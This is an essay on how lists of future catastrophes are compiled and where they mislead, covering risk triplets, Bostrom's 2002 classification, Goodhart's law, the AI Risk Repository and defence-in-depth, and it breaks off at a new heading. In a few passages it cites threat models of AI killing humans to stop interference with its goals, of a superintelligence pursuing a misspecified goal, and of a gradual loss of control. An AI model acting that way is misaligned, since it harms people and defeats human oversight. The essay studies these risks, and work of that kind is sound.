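# Listing Future Catastrophes: How Long-Term Risk Lists Are Built and Where They Mislead

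## What a list of future catastrophes contains and what it is used for

A list of future catastrophes is an inventory of ways humanity's long-term future could go badly. Typical entries are nuclear war, an engineered pandemic, an asteroid impact, artificial intelligence with badly chosen goals, and a permanent world dictatorship. The compilers usually give each entry a probability, or at least a rank, which they or their readers use to decide which dangers deserve attention first. Most of this work belongs to a small academic field, about two decades old, which the book chapter *Democratising Risk* calls Existential Risk Studies. The chapter says the field aims to identify such risks, map their causes, understand their ethical implications, and find ways to prevent or lessen them.

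The format comes from engineering and is older than the field. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, reduced a risk analysis to three questions about what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. The answers form a table in which each row holds a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and a measure *x* of the damage. The risk is the whole set of rows, {(*s*ᵢ, *p*ᵢ, *x*ᵢ)}. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) keeps this scheme and adds a time horizon. This matters for catastrophe lists because a 10 per cent chance of disaster within ten years calls for a very different response from a 10 per cent chance within ten thousand.

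### Scenarios, credences and the row for everything else

A scenario is a described path from a cause to an outcome, specific enough for somebody to give it a probability. "A laboratory releases an engineered virus, it spreads faster than vaccines do, and nobody survives" is a scenario, while "viruses" is too vague to be one. The virus itself is a hazard, the thing that starts the harm. Kaplan and Garrick use the example of the ocean, which is the same hazard for everyone who crosses it, but a great risk in a rowboat and a small one aboard the *Queen Elizabeth*. They also point out that even a scenario that looks specific covers many variants. In a reactor study, "pipe break" includes breaks of many kinds and sizes, each with slightly different damage. Every entry on a list is therefore a category, and the compiler chooses what it includes.

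Human extinction has never happened, so there is no frequency to look up. The probability a compiler lists for it is a credence, a person's degree of belief in a claim. Kaplan and Garrick explain such numbers with a basket of 1,000 numbered coupons. A probability of 0.632 means you are as confident in a claim as you are that a blind draw will produce number 632 or lower. You can report that degree of confidence about tomorrow's horse race or about the end of the world. When the evidence does not support a single number, some people hold a range instead, called an imprecise credence.

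The numbers add up only if the entries form a partition, a set of possibilities with no overlaps or gaps, so that exactly one must occur. The six faces of a die are an example. Catastrophe lists easily fall short of this, since a nuclear war in which one side also releases a pathogen belongs under two headings. In a footnote, Kaplan and Garrick told analysts to choose categories so that no event appears twice. Gaps were harder to handle. Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, an American study of accidents at nuclear power plants, had objected that the true list of scenarios is infinite while any written list is finite, and that the scenarios to worry about are the ones nobody has thought of. Kaplan and Garrick conceded the point and added one more row, *s*ₙ₊₁, defined to contain every scenario not already on the list.

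That row is the residual category, or catch-all. It makes the list logically complete, but nobody can examine its contents. People can easily confuse it with a miscellaneous category, which groups several scenarios that somebody has identified. If the compiler writes "other natural disasters" and has supervolcanoes and exploding stars in mind, the entry is miscellaneous. The residual category is for scenarios the compiler has not thought of. A story from Kaplan and Garrick is a good example of this condition, called unawareness. Some people put a rattlesnake in a Los Angeles man's mailbox. If asked beforehand whether reaching into the mailbox was risky, he would have answered "Of course not," because the possibility of a snake had not occurred to him, rather than because he had judged it unlikely.

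### Extinction, other existential catastrophes and s-risks

Extinction is the simplest outcome on these lists, but even its definition has to be narrowed. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, points out that humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only because of the heat death of the universe, so the worry must be about *premature* extinction. It also need not be a loss if *Homo sapiens* evolves into another species, or if people abandon a ruined Earth and live equally well elsewhere. She therefore narrows the concept to the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life.

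Some futures would be about as bad as extinction without killing everyone. Greaves's examples are a nuclear war or pandemic after which the survivors live at subsistence level and advanced civilisation never returns, a permanent worldwide totalitarian regime made possible by technology, and climate change that permanently reduces the number of people the Earth can support. An *existential catastrophe* is an event or process that destroys humanity's long-term potential, through extinction, unrecoverable collapse or unrecoverable dystopia. The phrase about long-term potential comes from the philosopher Toby Ord's definition, which is quoted in the forum post *are existential risks just about humanity*.

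People still disagree about what counts as an existential catastrophe. If the definition depends on how things actually turn out, a dictatorship that everyone thought was permanent but that fell after forty years was never one. Greaves leans towards a definition based on expected value, though she doesn't claim to have a conclusive argument for it. On that definition, the dictatorship's takeover counts if it destroyed most of the value one could reasonably have expected of the future at the time. She also notes that people disagree about whether early extinction would be enormously bad, or bad at all. Someone who adds up the welfare of everyone who will ever live would see it as a huge loss, but someone who gives relief from suffering a very strong priority over happiness may not.

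For that second person, the entries that matter most are s-risks, which are risks of suffering on a scale far beyond any that has existed so far. *Risks of Astronomical Suffering (S-risks)*, by ignoranceprior, Bensinger and eFish, uses roughly this threshold. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* instead uses "cosmically significant amounts" of suffering, meaning significant compared with the scale of the long-term future, which is a higher threshold if the future is large. The guide sorts s-risks by whether they arise incidentally, intentionally or naturally. The closest precedent it gives is factory farming. Meat production has killed at least 10 billion land animals a year since 1970, and the number had reached about 70 billion a year by 2020.

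These outcomes overlap. ignoranceprior and colleagues class s-risks as existential risks, reasoning that they would drastically curtail humanity's potential. That seems right for a future made up mostly of misery. It is less clear for an enormous, mostly happy civilisation with a small wretched minority, which could contain more suffering than all of history so far and still have realised most of its potential. Anyone who adds a probability of s-risk to a probability of existential catastrophe first has to decide whether such a future counts as both.

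### Bostrom's list of 2002

In *Existential Risks* (March 2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed ways humanity could die out and ways it could survive with its prospects ruined. He cites earlier surveys of such dangers in John Leslie's book *The End of the World* (1996) and a 2000 magazine article on twenty ways the world could end. He defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential." He sorted the outcomes into four classes, whose names play on T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending "not with a bang but a whimper". Three of the classes depend on the idea of *posthumanity*, meaning a society of technologically highly enhanced beings that humans might become.

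| Class | What happens | Entries, in Bostrom's order |
|---|---|---|
| Bangs | Earth-originating intelligent life goes extinct in a relatively sudden disaster, accidental or deliberate | 1. deliberate misuse of nanotechnology (self-replicating microscopic robots); 2. nuclear holocaust; 3. shutdown of a computer simulation in which humanity is living; 4. badly programmed superintelligence; 5. genetically engineered biological agent; 6. accidental misuse of nanotechnology; 7. *something unforeseen*; 8. physics disasters; 9. naturally occurring disease; 10. asteroid or comet impact; 11. runaway global warming |
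| Crunches | Human life goes on but can never develop into posthumanity | 1. resource depletion or ecological destruction; 2. a misguided world government or other static order that stops progress; 3. "dysgenic" pressures; 4. technological arrest; 5. *something unforeseen* |
| Shrieks | Posthumanity arrives, but in an extremely narrow band of what is possible and desirable | 1. takeover by an upload (a human mind copied into a computer); 2. flawed superintelligence; 3. repressive totalitarian global regime; 4. *something unforeseen* |
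| Whimpers | A posthuman civilisation gradually and irrevocably loses the things people value | 1. evolution erodes humanity's potential or core values; 2. an extraterrestrial civilisation kills everyone; 3. *something unforeseen* |

The order is a rough ranking by probability, which Bostrom offered as a basis for discussion rather than a firm claim. Every class includes a catch-all entry for risks nobody has imagined yet. In crunches, shrieks and whimpers it comes last, which may reflect a judgement about probability or may just be where catch-alls usually go. Among the bangs it is seventh of eleven, above physics disasters, natural disease, asteroids and runaway warming, so Bostrom must have meant that position as a ranking. He argued that it would be foolish to be confident that people have already imagined every significant risk, since future science may well reveal new ways to destroy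 the world.

Bostrom ranks unforeseen catastrophes above asteroids, and the available figures support this ranking. He cites an estimate that a body at least 1 km across hits the Earth about once in half a million years, or about 1 chance in 5,000 per century. Extinction would probably take a larger body, so the risk of extinction from an impact is lower still. Unforeseen catastrophes need only a combined risk higher than that to rank above asteroids.

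The list of bangs does less well as a partition, because it leaves out some hazards and its entries overlap. Bostrom excludes several hazards as too unlikely, including supervolcanoes, supernovae and gamma-ray bursts, and says they don't belong in the catch-all either, because they are foreseen. The list therefore omits their probability, however small. His main reason for worrying about physics disasters is that experiments keep turning up strange phenomena, and so may reveal more realistic dangers than the ones he describes. An unforeseen physics disaster would therefore fall under both entry 8 (physics disasters) and entry 7 (the catch-all). Badly programmed superintelligence also appears twice, as a bang if it kills everyone and as a shriek if it runs the world on faulty goals. This repetition does no harm, because the outcomes differ, but it means that no single entry covers the whole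 danger from superintelligence.

### Totals, rankings and budgets

People use such lists in three ways, all of which appear in Bostrom's paper. One is to estimate the total risk. Bostrom describes a "direct" method, which is to analyse each way of failing, assign it a probability, and subtract the sum from one to get the chance of success. He never did this calculation, because his list ranks the risks without giving them probabilities, as Ord's later table does. He still judged that putting the probability of existential disaster below 25 per cent "would be misguided", and that the best estimate might be considerably higher, though he attached no date to the figure. He relied partly on indirect arguments, such as the absence of any sign of extraterrestrial civilisations, which might mean that most civilisations destroy themselves. The 25 per cent is therefore best read as a considered opinion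 that the list helped to form.

Adding up the probabilities on a list gives the total risk only if the list is complete. Suppose a compiler lists four dangers, makes sure that they do not overlap, and gives each a probability of 3 per cent. Success then appears to have a probability of 88 per cent. If the dangers missing from the list add another 10 per cent, the correct figure is 78 per cent, and checking the four entries more carefully will not reveal the error.

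Omissions matter less when a list is used to rank the causes of catastrophe. Leaving out supervolcanoes does not change whether nuclear war ranks above asteroids. But the entries must be comparable, which means they should be similar in breadth and lead to similar outcomes within a similar time. Bostrom lists nanotechnology twice, with deliberate misuse first and accidents sixth, but gives nuclear war a single entry that covers both deliberate and accidental war. Had he split nuclear war in the same way, each half might have ranked lower, even though the danger was the same. He also suspected that films and novels lead people to overrate dramatic scenarios. This good-story bias would distort a ranking even if its entries were comparable.

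The remaining use is to divide money and attention, which depends on more than the size of each risk. Bostrom says that, other things equal, a risk is more serious if it is probable and if human action can significantly change that probability. He would leave conquest by hostile aliens to future generations, because nobody today can do anything about it. He ranks asteroids tenth of the eleven bangs but still recommends more funding for the programmes that map them, since some of the lesser risks are fairly cheap to counter. In a footnote he says that a million dollars could make a vast difference if spent on research into existential risks, but would be "like a drop in the ocean" if spent on world peace.

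Money can do more good against a less likely danger. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a given budget would lower the probability of danger A from 10 per cent to 9.9 per cent, or that of danger B from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. Although A is ten times as likely, the money does five times as much good on B, where it removes half a percentage point instead of a tenth. A funder guided only by a list of probabilities would spend it on A.

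### Goodhart's law

When funding and careers depend on the numbers in a list, people have a reason to care what those numbers are. The economist Charles Goodhart described the general problem in a 1975 paper on British monetary management. He wrote that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people put pressure on it "for control purposes." The popular version is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms that the popular version does not distinguish. In each, someone wants a goal *G* but cannot observe it directly, so they choose by a proxy *M*.

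In the *regressional* variant, the proxy is the goal plus some noise, *M* = *G* + noise, so selecting for the highest *M* also tends to select for high noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. The tallest recruits will tend to be better than average, but not by as much as their height suggests. If skill and noise are independent, with bell-shaped distributions of equal spread around zero, a candidate who scores 2 on the proxy has an expected skill of only 1. Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect unavoidable, while *Embedded Agency* treats it as the easiest to beat. Both are right, because a statistician can correct the estimate but cannot make an inexact proxy exact. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds only a very weak effect when the errors follow the bell-shaped normal curve. When huge errors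 are much more common, and follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's own, a higher score tends to go with a worse result among the top values of *M*.

The *extremal* variant occurs when the choice leads to conditions where the old relationship no longer holds. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for, so a rule that links its readings to storm damage works on ordinary days but fails in the worst storms. In the *causal* variant, the person in charge acts on the proxy in a way that breaks its link with the goal. A teacher who raises the marks in the register hasn't taught anyone anything, and the marks no longer show who has learned. The *adversarial* variant requires other people with aims of their own. In the usual example, which Manheim and Garrabrant treat as possibly legend, the British authorities in colonial India offered a reward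 for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to collect it.

Goodhart's law describes one kind of future that can go on a catastrophe list. Bostrom's badly programmed superintelligence, told to solve a mathematical problem, turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator and kills the person who asked. His evolutionary whimper follows the same pattern without a programmer. Competition favours whatever is economically productive, and the activities people value for their own sake die out because they are not productive. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) calls the case that ends in extinction "Extinction-level Goodhart's Law" and examines what sort of model researchers could use to learn about it.

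Goodhart's law can also affect the list itself. The written probability is a proxy for the real danger, and it comes under pressure when readers use it to allocate money. A funder who backs whichever entry has the highest estimate will tend to pick one that somebody has overestimated, as with the tall basketball players. A researcher whose salary depends on an entry has some reason to keep its estimate high. This can happen without a superintelligence or any Goodhart-like future among the entries, so even a list of only asteroids, volcanoes and comets would be vulnerable once funding depended on the estimates.

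## Finding the scenarios that end in extinction or collapse

Compilers have to think of a scenario before anyone can argue about its probability. They can collect entries from existing lists and from experts, follow a known hazard forward to see what it might cause, or look for systems whose failure would kill people all over the world. They can also start from extinction and work out what could have led to it. An engineered pandemic, which Bostrom lists fifth among his "bangs", is a good test case because it looks rather different depending on where the compiler starts.

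### Collecting what other people have listed

The easiest way to begin is to read the existing lists. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 journal article, points to several useful books, including Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), which analyses a range of extinction risks and compares how likely they are. Experts can add scenarios that nobody has published yet. They can be consulted through, for example, the Delphi technique, a procedure for collecting and collating expert judgements. Koessler and Schuett (2023) recommend it in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, partly because people can take part remotely and anonymously.

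Compilers of risk lists rarely explain how they collected their entries. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) do so in detail in *The AI Risk Repository*, which describes a public database of risks from artificial intelligence. The database covers far more than catastrophes, with entries ranging from plagiarism to pandemics, but its collection method would work for any subject.

On 4 April 2024, the team searched Scopus, a database of academic literature, and seven servers for unpublished papers. They looked for English-language records that combined a term for AI, a term such as "framework" or "taxonomy", and a term such as "risk" or "hazard". Adding records from citations and expert suggestions brought the total to 17,288. Two people screened titles and abstracts with software that learns from reviewers' decisions and moves the records most likely to be relevant to the front of the queue.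 The team planned to stop once they had met four conditions, including that the last 50 records contained nothing relevant and that four key papers had all turned up. But the fourth paper was still several thousand places down the queue, so they switched to a different model, and it turned up within two records. In the end they screened 7,945 of the 17,288 records.

The team read 91 documents in full and kept 43. Of these, 21 came from the database search, 13 from following citations and 9 from experts, so the search alone would have missed about half. Recommendations since then have added 31 more, for a total of 74 by December 2025.

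Five people then copied the name, description and page number of each risk into a spreadsheet, keeping the original wording where they could. The version of March 2026 holds 1,725 entries. The number of separate dangers is smaller, because more than three quarters of the documents include something on the safety and failures of AI systems, and the same worry appears under many names.

To code the entries, the team started with an existing classification, tried sorting the risks with it, and revised the categories until the risks fit. This produced two schemes. The causal scheme records whether a human or an AI system causes the risk, whether the outcome is intentional, and whether it occurs before or after the system is deployed. Each question also has an "Other" option. For cause, it covers risks that arise between people and AI systems and risks with no clearly stated cause. For intent,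 it covers risks with no stated intention, and for timing, risks that span both phases or have no stated time. About 21 per cent of the coded risks went into "Other" for cause, 30 per cent for intent and 25 per cent for timing.

"Other" is a miscellaneous category rather than a catch-all, so the 21 per cent is not evidence of how many AI risks are missing from the database.

The second scheme sorts the risks by kind of harm, into seven domains and 24 subdomains. The average document covered 8 of the 24 subdomains, and the most thorough covered 20. These gaps are the best argument for collecting from many sources. Risks from interactions among several AI systems appear in only 7 per cent of the documents, so a compiler who read three or four could easily have missed the subject.

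A compiler who collects this way will still miss whatever all the sources miss. Inclusion rules can also leave risks out. Slattery and colleagues wanted broad classifications, so they excluded documents about a single category of risk. That excludes a detailed study of one new danger, which is probably where a new danger would first appear. The starting classification also shapes what people notice. For the second scheme, the team began with a 2022 taxonomy of risks from language models. The risks that most often didn't fit it concerned system failures, security, and competition or poor governance among developers. The team noticed these gaps because they had hundreds of entries to test the taxonomy on, which the compiler of a short list would not have.

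The team accepted 22 of the first 44 documents that people recommended after the original search, but only 9 of the next 78. This drop may mean that few classifications of AI risk remain to be found. It is much weaker evidence that few risks remain unlisted, since people who recommend documents have mostly read the same ones. The database also doesn't record how likely or severe each risk is, so anyone looking for the entries that end in extinction would need another way to identify them.

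### Working forward from hazards

Bostrom starts most of his bangs with a hazard, such as a pathogen or a comet, and then describes how it might kill everyone. Koessler and Schuett describe a more orderly version called scenario analysis. Analysts choose a few driving forces, combine them in every consistent way, write a short story for each combination, and examine the stories for danger. Their example, from the energy industry, has two forces: whether natural gas development goes well, and whether the government directs the industry or leaves it alone. That makes four scenarios. Each additional two-way force doubles the number, so ten forces would make 1,024, and in practice analysts have to limit themselves to a few.

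For a pandemic, the two forces might be how easily a small group can make a dangerous virus and how quickly vaccines reach most of the world. The worst of the four stories combines easy production with slow vaccines. A compiler can then fill in the steps that lead to it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) uses a chain of hazard, event and consequence. The hazard is an AI model that can help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the event is the release of such an agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. Bostrom (2002) started from genetic technology instead, and imagined a tyrant, terrorist or lunatic using it to make a "doomsday virus" that stays hidden for a long time and then kills most of the people it infects.

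Starting from the hazard ties the story to evidence. Bostrom could cite Australian researchers who tried to make a contraceptive virus to control mice and accidentally produced a mousepox virus that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones. The case shows that a modified virus can be much deadlier than its makers intended, and that a vaccine may not fully protect against it. The virus did not affect humans, so the case doesn't show that anyone could make a human equivalent.

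The same case shows what a compiler can miss by working forward. The researchers were working on pest control, so someone listing hazards a year earlier would have had to suspect that contraception for mice could be one. Koessler and Schuett write that scenario analysis gives no guidance on which driving forces to choose, so the result depends on what the participants already know. They add that there is little evidence that scenarios produced this way come true.

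Compilers who work forward also tend to stop too soon. Chin's chain ends with mass death, which is enough for him because he is studying catastrophes in general, including those that kill several million people. The compiler of an extinction list still has to explain how a virus that kills millions goes on to kill everyone, and the hazard alone can't explain that.

### Working from the systems people depend on

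A compiler can also begin with what keeps people alive. *Classifying global catastrophic risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) divides a catastrophe into three parts: a critical system that fails, a way for the harm to spread around the world, and a failure to prevent or limit it. A system is critical if disturbing it beyond some limit could greatly reduce humanity's ability to survive in its current form. With a large asteroid, the food system fails because dust blocks the sunlight, the dust spreads through the atmosphere, and people lack the technology to deflect the asteroid.

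The critical systems range from physical conditions such as a stable climate, through cells and organs, to ecosystems and human systems such as health care and utilities. Some harms are global from the start because of their size, while others spread by air or water, through transport and communication networks, or by copying themselves, as viruses, computer worms and some ideas do. Prevention can fail among individuals, within institutions or between institutions, including countries.

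Avin and colleagues analyse a pandemic that begins with an accidental release from a laboratory. The pathogen attacks the human body, the system that fails in this scenario, and it copies itself and spreads through air, water and transport networks. The release may have happened because somebody lacked skill or misjudged the danger, because the laboratory had too few staff or the wrong incentives, or because the institutions overseeing it failed to monitor it or enforce the rules. Avin and colleagues contrast this with a pandemic that emerges because a country spent too little on watching for disease in animals. The two pandemics could look the same once people are ill, but better laboratory inspections would not help prevent the second.

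An engineered pandemic fits the same scheme, with a deliberate or accidental release at the beginning. The scheme gives the compiler a fuller account of what happens between the release and the final outcome. A virus that attacks only human bodies might also stop people from running power stations, water supplies and farms. Avin and colleagues point out that the failure of such higher-level systems can do more harm than the disturbance that set it off. A compiler who looked only at the virus's death rate would leave out the people who died because these services stopped.

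The scheme also makes it easier to see what different hazards have in common. An asteroid impact, a volcanic super-eruption and a nuclear war could all block sunlight and cause mass starvation. They are unrelated entries on a hazard list, but a compiler who puts them side by side can easily see that producing food without sunlight would help with all three.

Avin and colleagues also hope that their scheme will help people find dangers nobody has considered. Anyone can pick a system and a way for harm to spread, then look for something that would connect them. One of their examples is a virus that infects several species of fish and travels on ocean currents. A compiler who started from the usual hazards, or asked what is deadly to people, would not have found it. To count it as an extinction scenario, the compiler would still need to show that losing the fish would cause the collapse of something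 people cannot replace.

So far they have mostly used the scheme to sort dangers that were already known. Their worked table covers eight scenarios, which they chose partly because readers would find them familiar. They left failures of prevention out of the table because including them would split each scenario into many finer ones. They also acknowledge that their systems overlap, since ocean acidity, for example, depends partly on the carbon cycle. This overlap hardly matters for generating ideas, but it would matter to anyone adding up probabilities. They say that even a search of every combination would be no guarantee against "black swans", surprises that lie outside the scheme.

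### Working backward from extinction

Engineers often start from the accident and work backwards to its causes. In the fishbone method, which Koessler and Schuett also review, a team writes an unwanted event at the head of a diagram, draws in several categories of cause, and keeps asking "why?" or "how might that occur?" until the answers stop being useful. If the event is a burst aircraft tyre, one cause might be mismatched tyres, perhaps because somebody replaced an old tyre with a newer version.

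Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, apply similar reasoning to the whole species. Unprecedented harmful events are common, and nearly all of them pose essentially no risk of extinction. To kill everyone, a disaster has to get past three layers of defence. People avoid or discourage things that hurt them (prevention), they cooperate to contain a disaster that has begun (response), and some of them are likely to survive even a global disaster and rebuild (resilience). A compiler can therefore ask how a disaster would start, how it would reach global scale, and how it would kill everyone.

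Cotton-Barratt and colleagues classify the ways a disaster can get through each layer. It may have a *natural* origin. If a small group causes it, the harm may be unforeseen (*unseen*), foreseen but unintended (*accident*) or intended (*malicious*). If very many people cause it, the harm may be one that nobody has noticed yet (*latent*), one that people know about but fail to coordinate against (*commons*) or the result of *conflict*. The disaster reaches global scale because it starts *large*, because one step multiplies the damage enormously (*leverage*) or because it grows through many smaller steps (*cascading*). It may then kill people directly, by being everywhere (*ubiquity*), by travelling with them (*vector*) or through deliberate targeting (*agency*). Or it may destroy the environment they need (*habitat*) or some ability their descendants need (*capability*). They give five examples.

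| Scenario | How it starts | How it reaches global scale | How it gets everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorists release an engineered pandemic | Malicious | Cascading | Vector |
| An asteroid causes a long winter | Natural | Large | Habitat |
| A false alarm starts a nuclear war and a nuclear winter | Accident | Leverage | Habitat |
| A conventional proxy war turns nuclear and civilisation never recovers | Conflict | Leverage | Capability |
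| An AI system learns unexpectedly fast and kills humans to stop them interfering with its objectives | Unseen | Leverage | Agency |

The two nuclear wars show why one name may not be enough for a scenario. Better warning systems would make the first less likely but might do little to prevent the second, in which people use the weapons intentionally.

Seven origins, three ways of scaling and five endings make 105 combinations, of which the examples use five. Some of the rest make little sense, but a compiler can go through them looking for gaps. One combination is a latent origin, a large scale and a habitat ending. Asbestos was widely used before anyone realised that it damaged health. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also mention that an environmental change could push the number of healthy offspring below what a population needs to replace itself. Together, these suggest a scenario in which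 everyone uses a chemical for decades before anyone finds out that it makes their grandchildren infertile. Bostrom left gradual loss of fertility off his list of bangs because he thought it too unlikely to cause a global terminal disaster, and he may have been right. But someone working backward would at least have to consider it, because it could happen without an explosion, a malicious actor or a clear starting date.

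The pandemic scenario changes most when the compiler works backward from the outcome. To kill everyone directly, a virus would have to reach even submarine crews, people in shelters and isolated peoples. It would have to be extremely deadly and incubate long enough to spread everywhere before anyone noticed. A virus that killed 99.9999 per cent of eight billion people would still leave 8,000 alive. The main question would then be whether they could rebuild, which moves the scenario from "vector" towards "capability". An entry labelled only "engineered pandemic" combines these two scenarios, although shelters might help a great deal with one and hardly at all with the other.

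Cotton-Barratt and colleagues write the probability of extinction from a given risk as *p* = *c* × *g* × *e*, where *c* is the chance that the risk causes a catastrophe, *g* the chance that the catastrophe then becomes global, and *e* the chance that the global catastrophe ends in extinction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pandemic has a 20 per cent chance of starting, a 10 per cent chance of then becoming a global catastrophe, and a 1 per cent chance of then killing everyone. The probability of extinction is 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000. If a compiler judges that isolated groups would almost certainly survive and recover, *e* is close to zero and the compiler leaves the scenario off the extinction list, even if *c* and *g* are high.

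Working backward has its own gaps. Koessler and Schuett warn that a fishbone diagram leaves out feedback loops, and that a team that forgets a category of causes will also miss the causes in it. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues consider only extinction, not other ways of losing humanity's potential. Their three stages suit disasters that begin, spread and finish, and are harder to apply to a gradual loss. The stages are also little help in judging whether a particular virus is possible, so the compiler would still need a biologist for that.

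### The objection that hazards get too much attention

In *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018) object that researchers usually study existential risks with a single starting event and a concrete path to ruin. They argue that such a hazard is enough to end humanity but isn't necessary. Several lesser problems could together produce the same result, more slowly and perhaps with a higher probability, even if none of them would belong on a list of global catastrophes.

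They borrow a formula from the study of disasters, in which risk is hazard × vulnerability × exposure. Vulnerability means the weaknesses within human systems that make people more likely to succumb, and exposure is how much and in what way the hazard comes into contact with those weaknesses. In a pandemic, distrust of the authorities is a vulnerability if it leads people to refuse a vaccine, and crowded airports increase exposure. A population could get through an outbreak of the same virus or be ruined by it, depending on its vulnerability and exposure.

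Liu and colleagues also sort vulnerabilities and exposures by where they come from. Some exist because of what humans are or where they live, such as having lungs that a virus can infect. Others exist because nobody acted, as when a country never sets up disease surveillance, or because somebody acted badly, as when the surveillance system looks for the wrong symptoms. A few are deliberate, such as those a government might create by weakening international inspections to protect its own weapons programme. Someone compiling a list who started with the virus might miss all of these.

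Liu and colleagues also worry about how politicians will respond to a list. If it includes "pandemic", the obvious remedy is to improve vaccine production. Politicians can adopt that remedy, announce that they have dealt with the problem, and neglect the weaker institutions that would have to deliver the vaccine. Liu and colleagues accept that such direct technical remedies may be indispensable for some risks, but doubt that they will be enough.

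The objection is right about what hazard lists leave out, but there are good reasons to start with hazards. "Distrust of the authorities" is a condition rather than a scenario, and it can't be assigned a probability of causing extinction until someone specifies what it would make worse. The formula requires a hazard, because the product is zero if that term is zero, though Liu and colleagues show that the hazard need not be existential. Hazards are also often the best place to intervene. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note that prevention is often most effective at the source, because the people who create a risk usually have the most power to avoid it. A large enough asteroid impact has no small early stage at which people could contain the damage, so prevention, by finding and deflecting the asteroid, matters more than it does for a disaster that grows slowly.

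People who use hazards as headings can still spend some of the money on other parts of the risk. The terms in both formulas multiply, so halving any one of them halves the risk. A health service that halves vulnerability to a virus reduces the risk as much as a security rule that halves the chance of its release, if the other terms stay the same. A compiler can list hazards first, then ask what would make people less able to withstand each one, and then look for ordinary hazards that would become existential if enough of those weaknesses occurred together.

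### When several things fail together

That last step is difficult because there are so many combinations. Bostrom names ten bangs, not counting the catch-all, and these make 45 pairs and 120 groups of three. Many of these are not worth listing. For example, if humanity lives in a simulation and it is shut down, an asteroid makes no difference. The useful pairs are those in which one disaster removes a defence against the other.

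Cotton-Barratt and colleagues illustrate this with the deadliest accident in aviation history, in which two planes collided on a runway in Tenerife. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted flights to Tenerife, and the congestion meant that planes could no longer use separate routes for taxiing and take-off, which would have kept the two apart. In the same way, they say, two global catastrophes in quick succession might cause extinction when neither would have done so alone. A regional war, for example, might disrupt the cooperation needed to stop a pandemic.

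Chin draws on Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that small faults in complex, tightly linked systems can combine in ways nobody foresaw, even when each part appears to work as intended. His example is a highly optimised global supply chain in which a minor disruption sets off feedback loops and the whole system collapses. He distinguishes this from second-order harm, which results from people's reaction to an earlier effect. If automation caused mass unemployment, the political instability that followed would be a second-order harm.

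Chin classes attacks with biological and similar weapons as linear and first-order, meaning that misuse leads directly to harm. This describes the release of a pathogen well enough, but it fits the rest of a pandemic less well, because full hospitals, absent workers, supply shortages and government responses all affect one another. For failures of this kind, he suggests system-theoretic process analysis, a technique from safety engineering. Koessler and Schuett explain that analysts start from an unwanted event and look for ways in which the controls meant to prevent it might not have the intended effect. In a pandemic, this would include examining a measure such as a travel ban for side effects. For example, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note that traffic restrictions might slow research into a treatment as well as the virus.

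The report summarised in the blog post *What could go wrong?* reaches similar conclusions about how catastrophes escalate. The traits it lists include an ability to bypass established responses and an erosion of trust and cooperation, and it links many of the most dangerous paths to human decisions. A compiler can look for these traits when choosing which pairs of risks to examine. A collection of existing lists is less help here. Slattery and colleagues say their database does not capture interactions between risks, so someone could read all 1,725 entries without learning which two would be worst together.

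### Scenarios that make good stories

Even careful compilers have to decide which ideas are realistic enough to write down, and the good-story bias that Bostrom suspected can mislead them. When people have seen a plot many times, they may mistake its familiarity for plausibility. Bostrom asks when anyone last saw a film in which humanity suddenly dies out, without warning and with nobody to replace it. Such an ending may be much more probable than one in which heroes defeat an army of robots, but it would make a less entertaining film.

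Bostrom's remedy is to raise one's credence in dull scenarios and lower it in exciting ones. This would shift probability between the entries on a list, and it might also raise the total, because somebody survives in most stories. His dull scenario is sudden and has no plot, while the "boring apocalypses" of Liu and colleagues are slow and bureaucratic. Someone compiling a list could easily overlook both kinds.

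This correction calls for caution because, according to Bostrom, the evidence on how people estimate risks is ambiguous. Many researchers believe that the public overestimates well-publicised dangers such as plane crashes and murders, but he cites one study whose authors thought the data were consistent with people estimating risks fairly rationally. He also warns that even firm evidence about how people judge personal risks might not apply to how they judge the risk of the world ending.

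A list-maker can test for the bias by writing the same pandemic scenario in two ways. One version is a story with an ignored scientist, a villain and a race for the cure, and the other reads like an accident report. Each reader gets one version at random and estimates how likely the events are. If readers of the story give higher estimates, the storytelling has affected their judgement. Both versions must contain the same steps in the same order, because extra detail could change the estimates by itself.

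That test covers entries already on the list. To find scenarios that were left off, the compiler can ask one person to rate every scenario the team considered, including the rejected ones, for how good a film it would make. A second person, who hasn't seen those ratings, scores the evidence for each step. If the team kept the exciting scenarios and dropped dull ones with equally good evidence, it should reconsider the dropped ones. An exciting scenario may still belong on the list, such as nuclear war, which has inspired many films but involves weapons that already exist.

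## Finding the futures in which people survive and things go badly

A compiler can work backward from extinction because everyone agrees on what it is. People don't agree on what counts as a bad future in which humanity survives, and it may be impossible to say when such a future began. Chin, for example, describes a gradual loss of control over AI that comes from many systems and small disruptions, with no defining event at its start. A compiler who starts from a list of hazards would probably miss it. The compiler has to begin with what people value and ask how they could lose it or never get it.

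### Deciding which futures count as bad

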